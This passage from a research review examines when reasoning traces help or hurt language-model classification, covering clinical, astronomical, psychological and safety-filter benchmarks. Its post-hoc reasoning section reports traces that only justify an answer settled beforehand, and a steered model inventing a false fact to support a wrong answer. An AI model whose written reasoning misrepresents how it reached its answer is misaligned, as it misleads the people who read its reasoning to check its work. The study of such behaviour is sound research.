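| 1.7 | 39.4 → 50.3 | 59.9 → 75.9 | +4.3 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 58.3 → 65.7 | 76.8 → 82.7 | +5.2 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 61.7 → 67.4 | 81.1 → 81.3 | +6.1 | −0.6 |
| 14 | 63.8 → 67.9 | 83.5 → 83.3 | +3.4 | −2.2 |
| 30 | 62.5 → 68.4 | 81.3 → 83.8 | +4.7 | +0.7 |
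| 32 | 65.5 → 67.9 | 86.5 → 85.4 | +1.7 | −6.5 |
| 235 | 66.8 → 68.4 | 83.8 → 85.3 | +2.4 | −1.2 |

Thinking mode improved classification at every model size, by 1.6 to 12.3 points. It also helped the overall average more than chain-of-thought prompting did at every size. Since the model and tasks are the same, this is good evidence that the two kinds of reasoning have different effects. However, some of the gain in the smallest models may come from better formatting, and the researchers used the developer's recommended sampling settings, which can differ between the modes.

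Adding the chain-of-thought prompt while built-in reasoning was on lowered the average score of seven of the eight models. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 points whether built-in reasoning was on or off, which may point to a problem with the prompt or the answer format.

### Astronomical alerts

In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, which scans the northern sky and issues an alert when something changes. A model must decide whether the change is a supernova, a variable star, an active galactic nucleus (the bright centre of some galaxies), an asteroid or "bogus", meaning an error in the image. The test set contains 300 alerts of each kind, although these kinds are highly unbalanced in the real alert stream.

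Each alert comes with three images of 63 by 63 pixels: a new image, an older reference image and the difference between them. It also includes 19 measurements, such as the object's brightness, its distance from the nearest catalogued source and the number of earlier detections. The prompt defines these measurements and warns that some signs are ambiguous. For example, a bright patch next to a dark one often means that the new and reference images don't line up, but a slow-moving object can produce the same pattern.

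The model chooses the label in up to three steps. It first separates real objects from errors, then objects in the solar system from more distant ones, and finally chooses among the three distant types. In one alert, GPT-5.4 found no obvious source at the alert's position in the reference image. The nearest catalogued source was 7.2 arcseconds away, too far for a secure match. The survey had covered that position 1,503 times but had detected the object only once. No single fact is conclusive, but together they suggest a moving object, and GPT-5.4 correctly chose "asteroid".

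The table shows accuracy in percent for the five models that Chen and colleagues tested with thinking off and on. The last column gives the number of usable responses with thinking on.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change, points | Usable responses out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 60.6 | +11.7 | 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 35.0 | 44.3 | +9.3 | 1,500 |
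| GPT-5.4 | 43.7 | 51.1 | +7.4 | 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 25.5 | 26.7 | +1.2 | 967 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 22.3 | 8.4 | −13.9 | 317 |

The standard error of each large model's gain is about 1.8 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Human experts averaged 30.7% on a small sample, which suggests that the task is difficult.

The last two rows reflect the 20,000-token limit as well as the quality of the reasoning. Overall accuracy uses strict scoring, but the per-class accuracies seem to exclude unusable responses, so averaging them across the five classes gives a rough accuracy for usable responses. By this measure, the 35-billion-parameter model rises from 25% to 39% with thinking on, while the 4-billion-parameter model stays at about 24%. The 39% is probably too high, because the alerts that a model finishes may be easier than the rest. Still, thinking may substantially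 improve the 35-billion-parameter model, despite the apparent tie in overall accuracy.

With thinking on or off, the model had to write down the key evidence, a leading interpretation and an alternative before it gave the labels. The gains therefore measure what a thinking mode adds to a short written rationale, and the gain over labels alone could be larger or smaller. Thinking sometimes added only a modest amount of text. Claude's responses averaged 652 tokens with thinking off and 806 with it on.

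### Which alerts did thinking help with?

Most of the gains came from a few classes, and accuracy fell in some others. The figures are the percentages of alerts that the model labelled correctly, first with thinking off and then with it on.

| Class | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova | 79.7 → 84.0 | 14.3 → 38.7 | 56.7 → 18.0 |
| Active galactic nucleus | 6.0 → 7.3 | 7.0 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
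| Variable star | 95.7 → 91.0 | 92.3 → 95.3 | 77.0 → 73.3 |
| Asteroid | 3.3 → 57.3 | 81.0 → 75.7 | 17.0 → 80.7 |
| Bogus | 59.7 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 38.3 | 21.1 → 43.3 |

Asteroids account for 10.8 of Claude's 11.7 points. Qwen's overall accuracy rose by 9 points, but its recall for supernovae fell by more than two thirds. An astronomer using Qwen to look for supernovae would do better with thinking turned off.

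Thinking hardly helped with active galactic nuclei, and the best models classified most of them as variable stars. A single alert may lack the evidence needed to tell the two apart, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding measurements of brightness over time. The labels are another possible cause. They come from ALeRCE, an existing system for sorting these alerts, and the researchers selected examples using its image classifier's probabilities. A model's accuracy therefore partly measures its agreement with another classifier.

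Thinking also made Claude's grades for its own reasoning less useful. Each model graded its written reasoning from 0 to 5. With thinking off, Claude was right on 53.5% of the alerts with an average grade of at least 4 and on 39.5% of the others. With thinking on, the figures were 60.7% and 60.4%, so the grade no longer helped identify the alerts Claude was more likely to get wrong.

A strong model can also benefit from a prompt to reconsider. Chen and colleagues showed Claude its earlier answers to 35 alerts with low grades, without revealing whether they were right, and asked for a fresh analysis. With thinking off, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and it didn't make any correct answer wrong. GPT-5.4 with thinking on corrected six answers but got three wrong that it had previously got right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed none of its labels.

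### Labels based on written criteria

The astronomical task requires a model to apply stated criteria to several pieces of evidence. Lawyers do something similar when they decide whether a conclusion follows from a statute, as do social scientists when they label texts using a codebook that defines each category. Reasoning might help more with such tasks than with judging the tone of a review. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends step-by-step reasoning for complex labelling tasks, but this is practical advice, not a test result.

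In *Introducing HALC*, a study of codebook labelling, Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025) also note that the effectiveness of prompting strategies varies between models and tasks, and that a codebook that works reliably for people may not work for a language model. They therefore propose checking prompts against a small set of expert labels. In tests with more than three million requests, this procedure found prompts that produced reliable labels in different settings. If the best prompt depends on the model and the task, written criteria alone are not enough to predict that reasoning will help.

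The clinical inference tasks are more like legal entailment, since the model must decide whether one statement follows from another. Thinking mode added 6 to 16 points for the three smallest Qwen3 models. For the other five, the change ranged from −1.1 to +2.5 points. A reasoning trace can therefore add little even when a task requires inference, because a capable model already gets most answers right without one.

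### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The best-supported explanation is the difference between prompted reasoning and thinking modes, because the Qwen3 results come from the same model and tasks. It can't be the whole explanation, since Claude also improved when prompted to review its answers.

Model strength explains less of chain-of-thought's effect than the two studies suggest. On clinical text, weaker models did not lose more points from chain-of-thought prompting than stronger ones, and the smallest Qwen3 models gained most from thinking mode on classification. On astronomical alerts, larger models gained more, but truncation exaggerates that pattern. The 4-billion-parameter model's results suggest that a very small model may still be unable to use a long trace on a task this difficult.

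Neither study tests separately whether thinking helps because a task requires combining evidence according to stated criteria. *AstroAlertBench* has only one labelling task, so there is no simpler task to compare it with. The clinical tasks don't allow a clear comparison either, because Wu, Gu and colleagues took many of the instructions from annotation guidelines and the datasets' papers. The number of labels seems an unlikely explanation for the gain, since thinking had mixed effects on Amazon reviews, which also have five labels. Researchers could test the role of criteria directly by giving a model the same alerts with and without the written definitions, or with fewer measurements, and checking whether the gain from thinking changes.

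## Why can a reasoning trace lower accuracy?

Prompt wording and unreadable responses probably explain part of the accuracy losses described in the last two sections. Researchers have also proposed several ways the reasoning itself could lower accuracy. The best evidence comes from tasks that a model has to learn from examples in the prompt, because experimenters changed or moved the trace in those tasks and measured the effect. The popular idea that models "overthink" easy inputs is based mainly on correlations and on examining wrong answers.

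### Is the answer settled before the trace begins?

A model may choose a label before it writes any reasoning, so that the trace only justifies that choice. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for it in five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from given facts.

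For 500 training questions, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the trace. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for a token. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". The result is a direction, w. The more closely the hidden state for a new question points along w, the more likely the model is to end with "yes". A simple predictor like this is called a probe.

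The table shows percent accuracy, first for direct answers and then with reasoning. The last row gives the probe's AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe scores a question the model will answer "yes" higher than one it will answer "no".

| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sport | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.1 → 77.2 | 78.6 → 81.2 | 67.2 → 76.4 | 62.4 → 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.4 → 87.8 | 89.8 → 88.6 | 77.8 → 89.0 | 65.4 → 89.6 |
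| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 77.6 → 67.2 | 85.8 → 85.4 | 66.4 → 74.2 | 64.2 → 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78.8 → 78.8 | 88.0 → 86.6 | 69.8 → 81.0 | 72.4 → 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 87.0 | 87.0 → 86.4 | 79.6 → 87.0 | 78.4 → 88.6 |
| **Average change** | +1.2 | −0.2 | +9.4 | +9.7 |
| **Average AUROC of the probe** | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.748 |

On anachronisms and social questions, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model began reasoning, and reasoning added little accuracy on average. On logic, the answer was less predictable and the gain was larger. But reasoning can still help when the answer is predictable, since the probe also did well on sport, where every model gained at least 7 points.

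Post-hoc reasoning better explains why a trace might have no effect than why it might do harm, since accuracy doesn't change if the model only defends the answer it would have given anyway. The trace may not have caused the one large loss in the table, Qwen 2.5 1.5B's 10-point drop on the anachronism questions. With reasoning, the model got a third of these questions wrong, but the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.988, so most of those errors were predictable before the trace began. This suggests that the different prompt, which included worked examples, caused much of the loss. It isn't proof, because the probe may also detect features of a question that predict how the reasoning will go.

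Cox and colleagues also took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the trace with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Editing the trace to point to the wrong answer had more effect, changing 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms and 10% to 38% on social questions. So a faulty trace can overturn even an answer that the model could give without reasoning.

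Such tests can exaggerate the influence of reasoning if the edited trace states the wrong answer. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting the last step, which contained the answer, cut accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the second-to-last step had no measurable effect. Cox and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring that the edited traces not state the answer.

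To find out whether w affects the answer or only predicts it, they added it to the hidden state h at every token that the model wrote:

h ← h + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the steering, and its sign sets the direction, towards "yes" or "no". Steering flipped correct answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. The model first answered one sports question correctly. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this invented fact to support the wrong answer.

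A language model judged a random sample of 200 traces with flipped answers and found that most drew a conclusion that didn't follow from their premises. Of these, 40 had true premises and 108 had a false one. Another 47 used a false premise to reach a conclusion that did follow from it, as in the Messi example. The steering also acted on the answer tokens, so it may have changed some labels directly rather than through an earlier commitment. It had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in the study trained to reason, so these results may not apply to thinking modes.

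### Does deliberation give minor evidence too much weight?

After reading model outputs, Huang and Wang proposed that reasoning makes models weigh evidence that they should ignore. Thinking models often looked for small faults in clearly positive film reviews, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed the label to negative. Huang and Wang argue that a choice between positive and negative depends on the dominant impression, not on weighing competing evidence.

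This is a hypothesis, since they didn't report how often it happened or edit the reviews or traces to see whether the label would change back. A model might also mention the subplot because it already leans towards "negative", which would be post-hoc reasoning. Turning thinking on hardly changed the average score on film reviews, so there is little harm to explain.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give an example that looks like over-deliberation. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the funniest misspelling of the band name "Counting Crows". Its direct answer, "counting brows", was right. With reasoning, the model identified the pun but rated it less clever than "mounting crows", which it chose instead. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on this task from 71% to 62%, but one example can't show that the extra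 consideration caused the error.

Researchers could test this by adding a small complaint to clearly positive reviews and counting how many labels change with and without reasoning. They could also delete the sentence about the subplot from a trace and measure the label probability again.

If over-deliberation is common, reasoning should often turn right answers into wrong ones. The average change in accuracy can hide this, so researchers need to count both the answers that reasoning corrects and those it spoils. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did this for 77 questions from the American law school admission test. Thinking corrected four answers by GPT-5 and six by Claude Opus 4, and neither model lost a correct one. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, thinking raised Claude's accuracy by 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension, which is closer to text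 classification.

Reasoning may be more likely to lower accuracy on trick questions. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt in some categories where the model's first intuition was sometimes right, such as simple physics. The proposed explanation is that longer deliberation can lead the model to abandon a correct answer, but this is again an interpretation of the scores.

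### Are some patterns easier to learn without words?

People sometimes do worse at a task when they have to put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six tasks from psychology on which this happens and scaled them up for language models. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | Why verbal thinking may hurt people | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
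|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string of letters follow the same hidden grammar as 15 examples? | they can sense the pattern but not state it | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Which of five pictures shows the person in the first picture? | words describe faces poorly | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | they look for a simple rule | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Can two statements both be true? (one of three sets) | explaining a contradiction makes it harder to notice | 53.2% | 93.9% |
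| How much water makes two tilted glasses spill at the same angle? | picturing the movement works better | 38% | 40% |
| Which of four apartments is best? (average of three levels) | they can't remember all the facts | 61% | 63% |

Reasoning hurt GPT-4o on the first three tasks but not on the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that models don't share those human limits because they were trained on a lot of formal logic and can access every fact about the apartments. Comparing models with people helps find tasks where reasoning may lower accuracy, but it doesn't reliably predict them.

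The grammar and vehicle tasks both involve classification from labelled examples. On the grammar task, seven of the eight models that answered with both prompts did worse with reasoning, by 2 to 23 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. The study's largest reported loss, 36 points, comes from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it may reflect differences between the models other than reasoning.

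The vehicle task gives the clearest evidence of why reasoning can lower accuracy. One feature matched the label for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle individually. The model went through the list repeatedly and was told after each guess whether it was correct. With direct answers, GPT-4o labelled all ten vehicles correctly by the second or third pass. With reasoning, it still got only about eight right after 15 passes, the score it would get by using that one feature alone. When Liu and colleagues told the model to match licence plates, chain-of-thought prompting did as well as direct answers. Since only the reasoning instructions changed, the loss probably came from the strategy the model used when it reasoned without that instruction.

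In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss on puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from examples. They tested 16 models on nine datasets of number lists, grids of symbols and invented languages. Average accuracy was about 30% for direct answers and 25% with chain-of-thought prompting. The gap widened as they increased the number of examples from 3 to 15 on the two datasets that allowed it. The models had to write a new list or sentence instead of choosing a label, so the results apply to classification only indirectly.

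The models were worse at stating the rule than at applying it once told it. In one puzzle, the correct output is every number after the first zero. Llama 3.1 405B stated a rule that would have produced the wrong list, but then wrote the correct list. Among the number-list puzzles that models solved with reasoning, Zheng and colleagues found that a wrong stated rule with a right direct answer was 7.5 times as common as the reverse. *MIRAGE* (2024) likewise found that models were noticeably worse at stating a rule than at predicting a new example from the same facts. A model can evidently pick up a pattern that it can't describe, and a wrong description may then interfere with its answer.

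Models trained to reason didn't clearly overcome the problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5%), while o1-mini and QwQ-32B did worse than both.

No one appears to have repeated either study on the models of 2026. The closest later experiments use different tasks:

- **Hidden rules of games:** In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached 55% to 65% on one unusual chess rule, while their reasoning counterparts stayed below 25%. This compares models with different training.
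- **Operations on characters:** *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared thinking on and off in the same model. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with thinking off and 0.819 with it on. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always thinks, was nearly perfect on some of the tasks.
- **Questions about logic and images:** In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models did better on four of six benchmarks but worse than ordinary models on LogiQA2, which the study classes as pattern matching.

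Newer models can therefore still lose accuracy when they reason, but none of these experiments isolates the difficulty of putting a pattern into words.

### Is length itself harmful?

Wrong answers often follow long traces. According to a review in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2025) found that incorrect responses to hard problems used 225% more tokens and switched between lines of thought much more often. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as traces get longer.

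As with financial sentiment, difficulty could produce this correlation even if length did no harm. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy reviews right with 100-token traces and 60% of hard reviews right with 400-token traces. Long traces would look harmful even if the model also got 95% and 60% right when answering directly. Comparing the two kinds of answer on the same reviews solves this problem, because the difference would then be zero for both easy and hard reviews. The clinical study in the previous section paired answers by item in this way and still found larger losses with longer traces.

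Pairing removes only the difficulty that affects both conditions, and it can't show why a trace became long. Suppose now that all reviews are equally hard and that direct answers are right 80% of the time. In three runs out of four, the reasoning goes well, takes 100 tokens and ends in the right label 90% of the time. In the fourth, the model gets confused, writes 400 tokens and is right 50% of the time. Overall accuracy with reasoning is:

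0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

Reasoning makes no difference to accuracy on average. But if researchers sort the same paired results by trace length, reasoning seems to raise accuracy by 10 points when traces are short and lower it by 30 when they are long. The model's confusion causes both the length and the errors. Wang and colleagues explained their own result in a similar way. They called it "underthinking", meaning that the models gave up on promising lines of reasoning too early and had to keep starting again.

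Only experiments that vary the length can separate these explanations. Zheng and colleagues told six models to write meaningless text before the answer, either one to eight Shakespeare sonnets of about 150 tokens each or a countdown from as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew, although the filler contained no reasoning that could be wrong. The researchers also removed the final answers from real traces and placed the traces before the examples, so that nothing came between the examples and the answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answers.

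Distance from the examples therefore seems to do some harm. The content of the trace also matters, because on two datasets even longer filler lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did. Filler isn't always harmful, since in the experiment by Wei and colleagues described in the first section, replacing the reasoning with a row of dots left accuracy on yes-or-no questions about sport almost unchanged. Harm from distance may not affect a classifier whose prompt contains only instructions, because the prompt has no examples.

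*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that in tasks about what other people know or believe, long reasoning was associated with failure, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. The models also tended to start from the answer options and try to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options. A classifier's prompt usually lists all the labels, so a model could take the same shortcut when classifying.

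### Is the written trace necessary for the gain?

Where reasoning does help, the benefit may not depend on writing out the whole trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas showed this by changing one hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked for a direct answer. They tested two models on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and yes-or-no questions, and followed the same steps for each question:

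1. The model writes a chain-of-thought response, and the software saves the hidden state at each token.
2. The software inserts each saved state, one at a time, at the end of the direct prompt and checks whether the model now answers correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of the states passed this test.
3. It averages the states that passed (c⁺) and those that failed (c⁻), and calculates a direction proportional to c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.
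4. It rotates the original hidden state at the end of the direct prompt to point in that direction, keeping its size the same, and lets the model answer.

The table shows average accuracy over the 25 tasks, in percent, and the average number of tokens that Llama wrote.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69 | 77 | 197 |
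| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85 | 86 | 19 |
| Rotated towards the average of the failed states | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| Rotated towards the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 | 8 |

Both models were more accurate with the question's own direction than with chain-of-thought prompting, and they wrote about a tenth as much. They still wrote out some working when a task required it. Llama averaged 39 tokens on school mathematics but only 3 on true-or-false logic expressions. Reasoning had lowered Llama's accuracy on the misspelled names, but the rotation raised it to 93%.

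These figures are not a fair measure of what the model could do by itself, because step 2 needs the correct answer. If the correct answer is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" passes the test, so the direction may simply encode the correct answer. Consistent with this, rotating towards the failed states lowered Llama's accuracy to 7% on the logic expressions and 5% on StrategyQA, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. Some of those responses may have been counted as wrong because they were unreadable.

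A leaked label explains the arithmetic results less convincingly. On one problem, Llama's direct answer was 121, but after the rotation it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71" and got the right answer. In such cases, the direction seems to start a short calculation that the direct prompt had suppressed.

No one can yet use this method on a new input. Mehrafarin and Konstas calculated an average direction for each task, but using it was no more accurate than answering directly, even on the questions they had averaged over. They also trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy again stayed at the level of direct answers.

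## Does reasoning help when false alarms must be rare?

Reasoning hasn't helped in most tests so far. It often makes a safety filter more accurate overall, but some of the filter's mistakes then score as high as its correct decisions. A strict limit on false alarms therefore makes the filter miss many cases it should catch. In the main study, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was lower with reasoning for every model on both tasks. But each score came from a single reasoning trace, and averaging over several might recover part of the loss.

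### Setting a threshold

A service that checks millions of messages could block too many innocent users if it flagged everything a model calls unsafe. Its operators therefore choose a false positive rate they can accept, such as 1%. They rank a sample of harmless messages by the model's score for "unsafe" and set the threshold so that only the top 1% reach it. Recall is then the share of unsafe messages that reach the same threshold.

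Only the order of the scores matters here. If scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 became 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the operators could move the threshold and flag exactly the same messages. A filter that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to move, so if it wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, the operators can't lower that to 1%.

Accuracy and F1 measure a classifier's performance at one threshold, usually 0.5. AUROC covers all thresholds, but false positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to its value. A model can therefore have a high AUROC and still score a few harmless messages higher than most harmful ones.

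### Safety classifiers trained to reason

The evidence that reasoning helps consists mostly of F1 scores. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models to write a reasoning trace before giving three labels: whether a user's request is harmful, whether a model's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Existing datasets had the labels but no reasoning, so GPT-4o wrote the reasoning after seeing the correct labels. This produced 127,544 examples with an average of 3.6 steps each. In a second stage, the researchers took inputs for which some sampled traces led to right labels and others to wrong ones, and trained the model to prefer the traces that led to right labels.

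The table shows F1 on 13 test sets, averaged within each task.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmful replies | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters | 81.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 84.1 |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 77.7 | 79.1 | 88.5 | 81.8 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 78.0 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 82.0 |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8 billion | 68.5 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 70.0 | 69.4 | 81.7 | 73.7 |
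| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompt | 78.0 | 74.5 | 83.4 | 78.6 |

The lead over LLaMA Guard 3 is large, but the two models also had different training data. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a direct classifier on the same four datasets without the traces. At 8 billion parameters it averaged 67.5, compared with 83.3 for the model after its first stage of reasoning training. Some of this 16-point gap evidently comes from a problem with mixing the datasets rather than from the missing traces. The direct classifier scored only 56.6 on refusals, while another trained on just one of the four datasets scored 87.7 on refusals and averaged 78.9.

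A later experiment found no gain from the traces. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters on GuardReasoner's data, either with the traces or with only the labels. Each version made one pass through the data, and Na repeated the training with three random seeds. Average F1 was 81.35 with traces and 81.42 without. The released GuardReasoner model of that size, which had more training, scored 82.05 in the same evaluation.

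Classifiers built since then use more elaborate reasoning. One, ARBITER, writes the most plausible harmless interpretation of a request, then the most plausible harmful one, and compares them. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), ARBITER's F1 scores on three benchmarks were 87.2, 89.1 and 82.3, while the best classifier without reasoning, trained on the same data, scored 87.5, 88.9 and 82.2.

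ARBITER did better on a benchmark it had not trained on, beating the best direct classifier with the same training data in five of six tests, by up to 6.3 points. Liu and colleagues had predicted this kind of advantage, arguing that reasoning frees a classifier from a fixed list of harms. But the models differ in more than reasoning, so this result is weaker evidence than Na's comparison. Islam and colleagues also trained a successor, LR-Guard, that replaces the written stages with 32 special tokens and processes them in a single pass. It matched or beat ARBITER on most of the tests, so the written text itself may not be necessary.

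F1 scores don't show how well a classifier works when false alarms must be rare. On one dataset, GuardReasoner scored 91.1 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, compared with 83.0 for another system, R2-Guard. But R2-Guard also reasons, so the result doesn't show what reasoning adds.

### Higher accuracy, lower recall

Chegini and colleagues measured recall at strict false positive rates in two tasks. The first was to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. The second was to detect "hallucinations", here meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support. They tested three groups of models with and without reasoning:

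- **Models trained for the task:** Llama 3 8B, trained on GuardReasoner's data for safety, and two sizes of Lynx, a hallucination detector.
- **Ordinary models:** two Llama 3 and three Qwen2.5 models, with a prompt that asked for reasoning or for the label alone.
- **Reasoning models:** QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For direct answers, the researchers left the thinking section empty.

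With reasoning, the score was the probability of the "unsafe" or "hallucinated" label after the finished trace. The table gives average percentages over nine safety datasets and six hallucination datasets, first without reasoning and then with it. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Safety, accuracy | Safety, recall | Hallucination, accuracy | Hallucination, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
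| Trained for the task (Llama 3 8B; Lynx 8B) | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 81.7 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 32.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 → 82.4 | 39.8 → 16.1 | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen version | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 | 81.4 → 85.0 | 51.3 → 35.0 |

Across all the models, reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 such comparisons and lowered recall in all 19, though sometimes by only a point or two.

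The disadvantage of reasoning shrinks when more false alarms are allowed. Lynx 8B caught more hallucinations without reasoning at a false positive rate of 1%, about the same number either way at 3%, and more with reasoning at 15% (77.9% compared with 71.6%). The safety model trained on GuardReasoner's data still had lower recall with reasoning at 5% (46.0% compared with 62.6%).

On safety, part of the accuracy gain from reasoning may come from the default threshold of 0.5. With reasoning, the trained safety model was 15 points more accurate on OpenAI's moderation dataset, but its AUROC was lower (0.921 compared with 0.950). The scores without reasoning separated safe from unsafe inputs better overall, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them. A threshold chosen on a small labelled sample might have closed much of the accuracy gap.

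Reasoning helped more in hallucination detection, where AUROC rose in 7 of 10 comparisons. On questions about company finances, QwQ's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%. Checking such answers can involve calculation, where Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning helps most. But recall at the strict threshold rose only from 10% to 16%.

### A million inputs

Suppose the trained safety model checks a million inputs, of which 10,000 (1%) are unsafe. At a false positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 safe inputs, whether or not it reasons.

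| Setting | False alarms | Unsafe inputs caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, false positive rate of 1% | 9,900 | 4,000 | 29% |
| Reasoning, 1% | 9,900 | 1,380 | 12% |
| Reasoning, 3% | 29,700 | 3,220 | 10% |
| Reasoning, 5% | 49,500 | 4,600 | 9% |
| Reasoning, default threshold | about 151,500 | 7,690 | 5% |

For the same number of false alarms, direct answers catch almost three times as many unsafe inputs as reasoning does. To catch 4,000 unsafe inputs with reasoning, operators would have to accept three to five times as many false alarms. The default threshold catches the most unsafe inputs but flags about 20 harmless inputs for each unsafe one.

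These figures are only a rough guide to how a filter would perform in real use. The 40.0% and 13.8% are averages of recall on separate datasets, each with its own threshold, whereas a working filter usually applies one threshold to mixed traffic. Some of the datasets are also small. In one, the published percentages imply 78 harmful replies and 368 safe ones, so a false positive rate of 1% allows only three false alarms. Recall there fell from 78% to zero with reasoning, which could happen if just four safe replies scored higher than every harmful one. Results from the larger datasets are more reliable, and they also show large drops in recall.

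### Why confident mistakes are so costly

With reasoning, most of the trained model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the label was wrong. Without it, scores were more often between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers tended to be less certain. The harmless message mentioned earlier, whose score rose from 9% to 99% during the trace, was a typical false alarm. Chegini and colleagues averaged over all false alarms and found that the probability of the wrong label rose steadily towards certainty, token by token, in several models and on both tasks.

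Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers selected inputs that the model ended up flagging. The model presumably becomes more certain about correctly flagged inputs too. Pushing scores towards 0 and 1 lowers recall only if harmless inputs rise above harmful ones, or if so many scores end up nearly equal that the threshold can't separate them.

A simple calculation shows how little order can remain. At the default threshold, the trained model flagged 88.4% of the unsafe requests in a dataset called ToxicChat and 6.7% of the safe ones. If the scores above the threshold were in random order, cutting false alarms from 6.7% to 1% would cut correct flags in the same proportion:

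recall at 1% = 88.4% × (1 / 6.7) = 13.2%

The next table compares this estimate with the measured recall on four of the larger datasets, in percent.

| Dataset | Random order | Measured, with reasoning | Measured, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13.2 | 27.3 | 63.0 |
| WildGuard, requests | 11.2 | 23.7 | 60.2 |
| BeaverTails | 5.0 | 8.4 | 30.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 2.2 | 1.9 | 13.0 |

After a reasoning trace, the scores of flagged inputs still contain some information on the first three datasets, but far less than the direct scores do. On SafeRLHF, they rank these inputs no better than chance.

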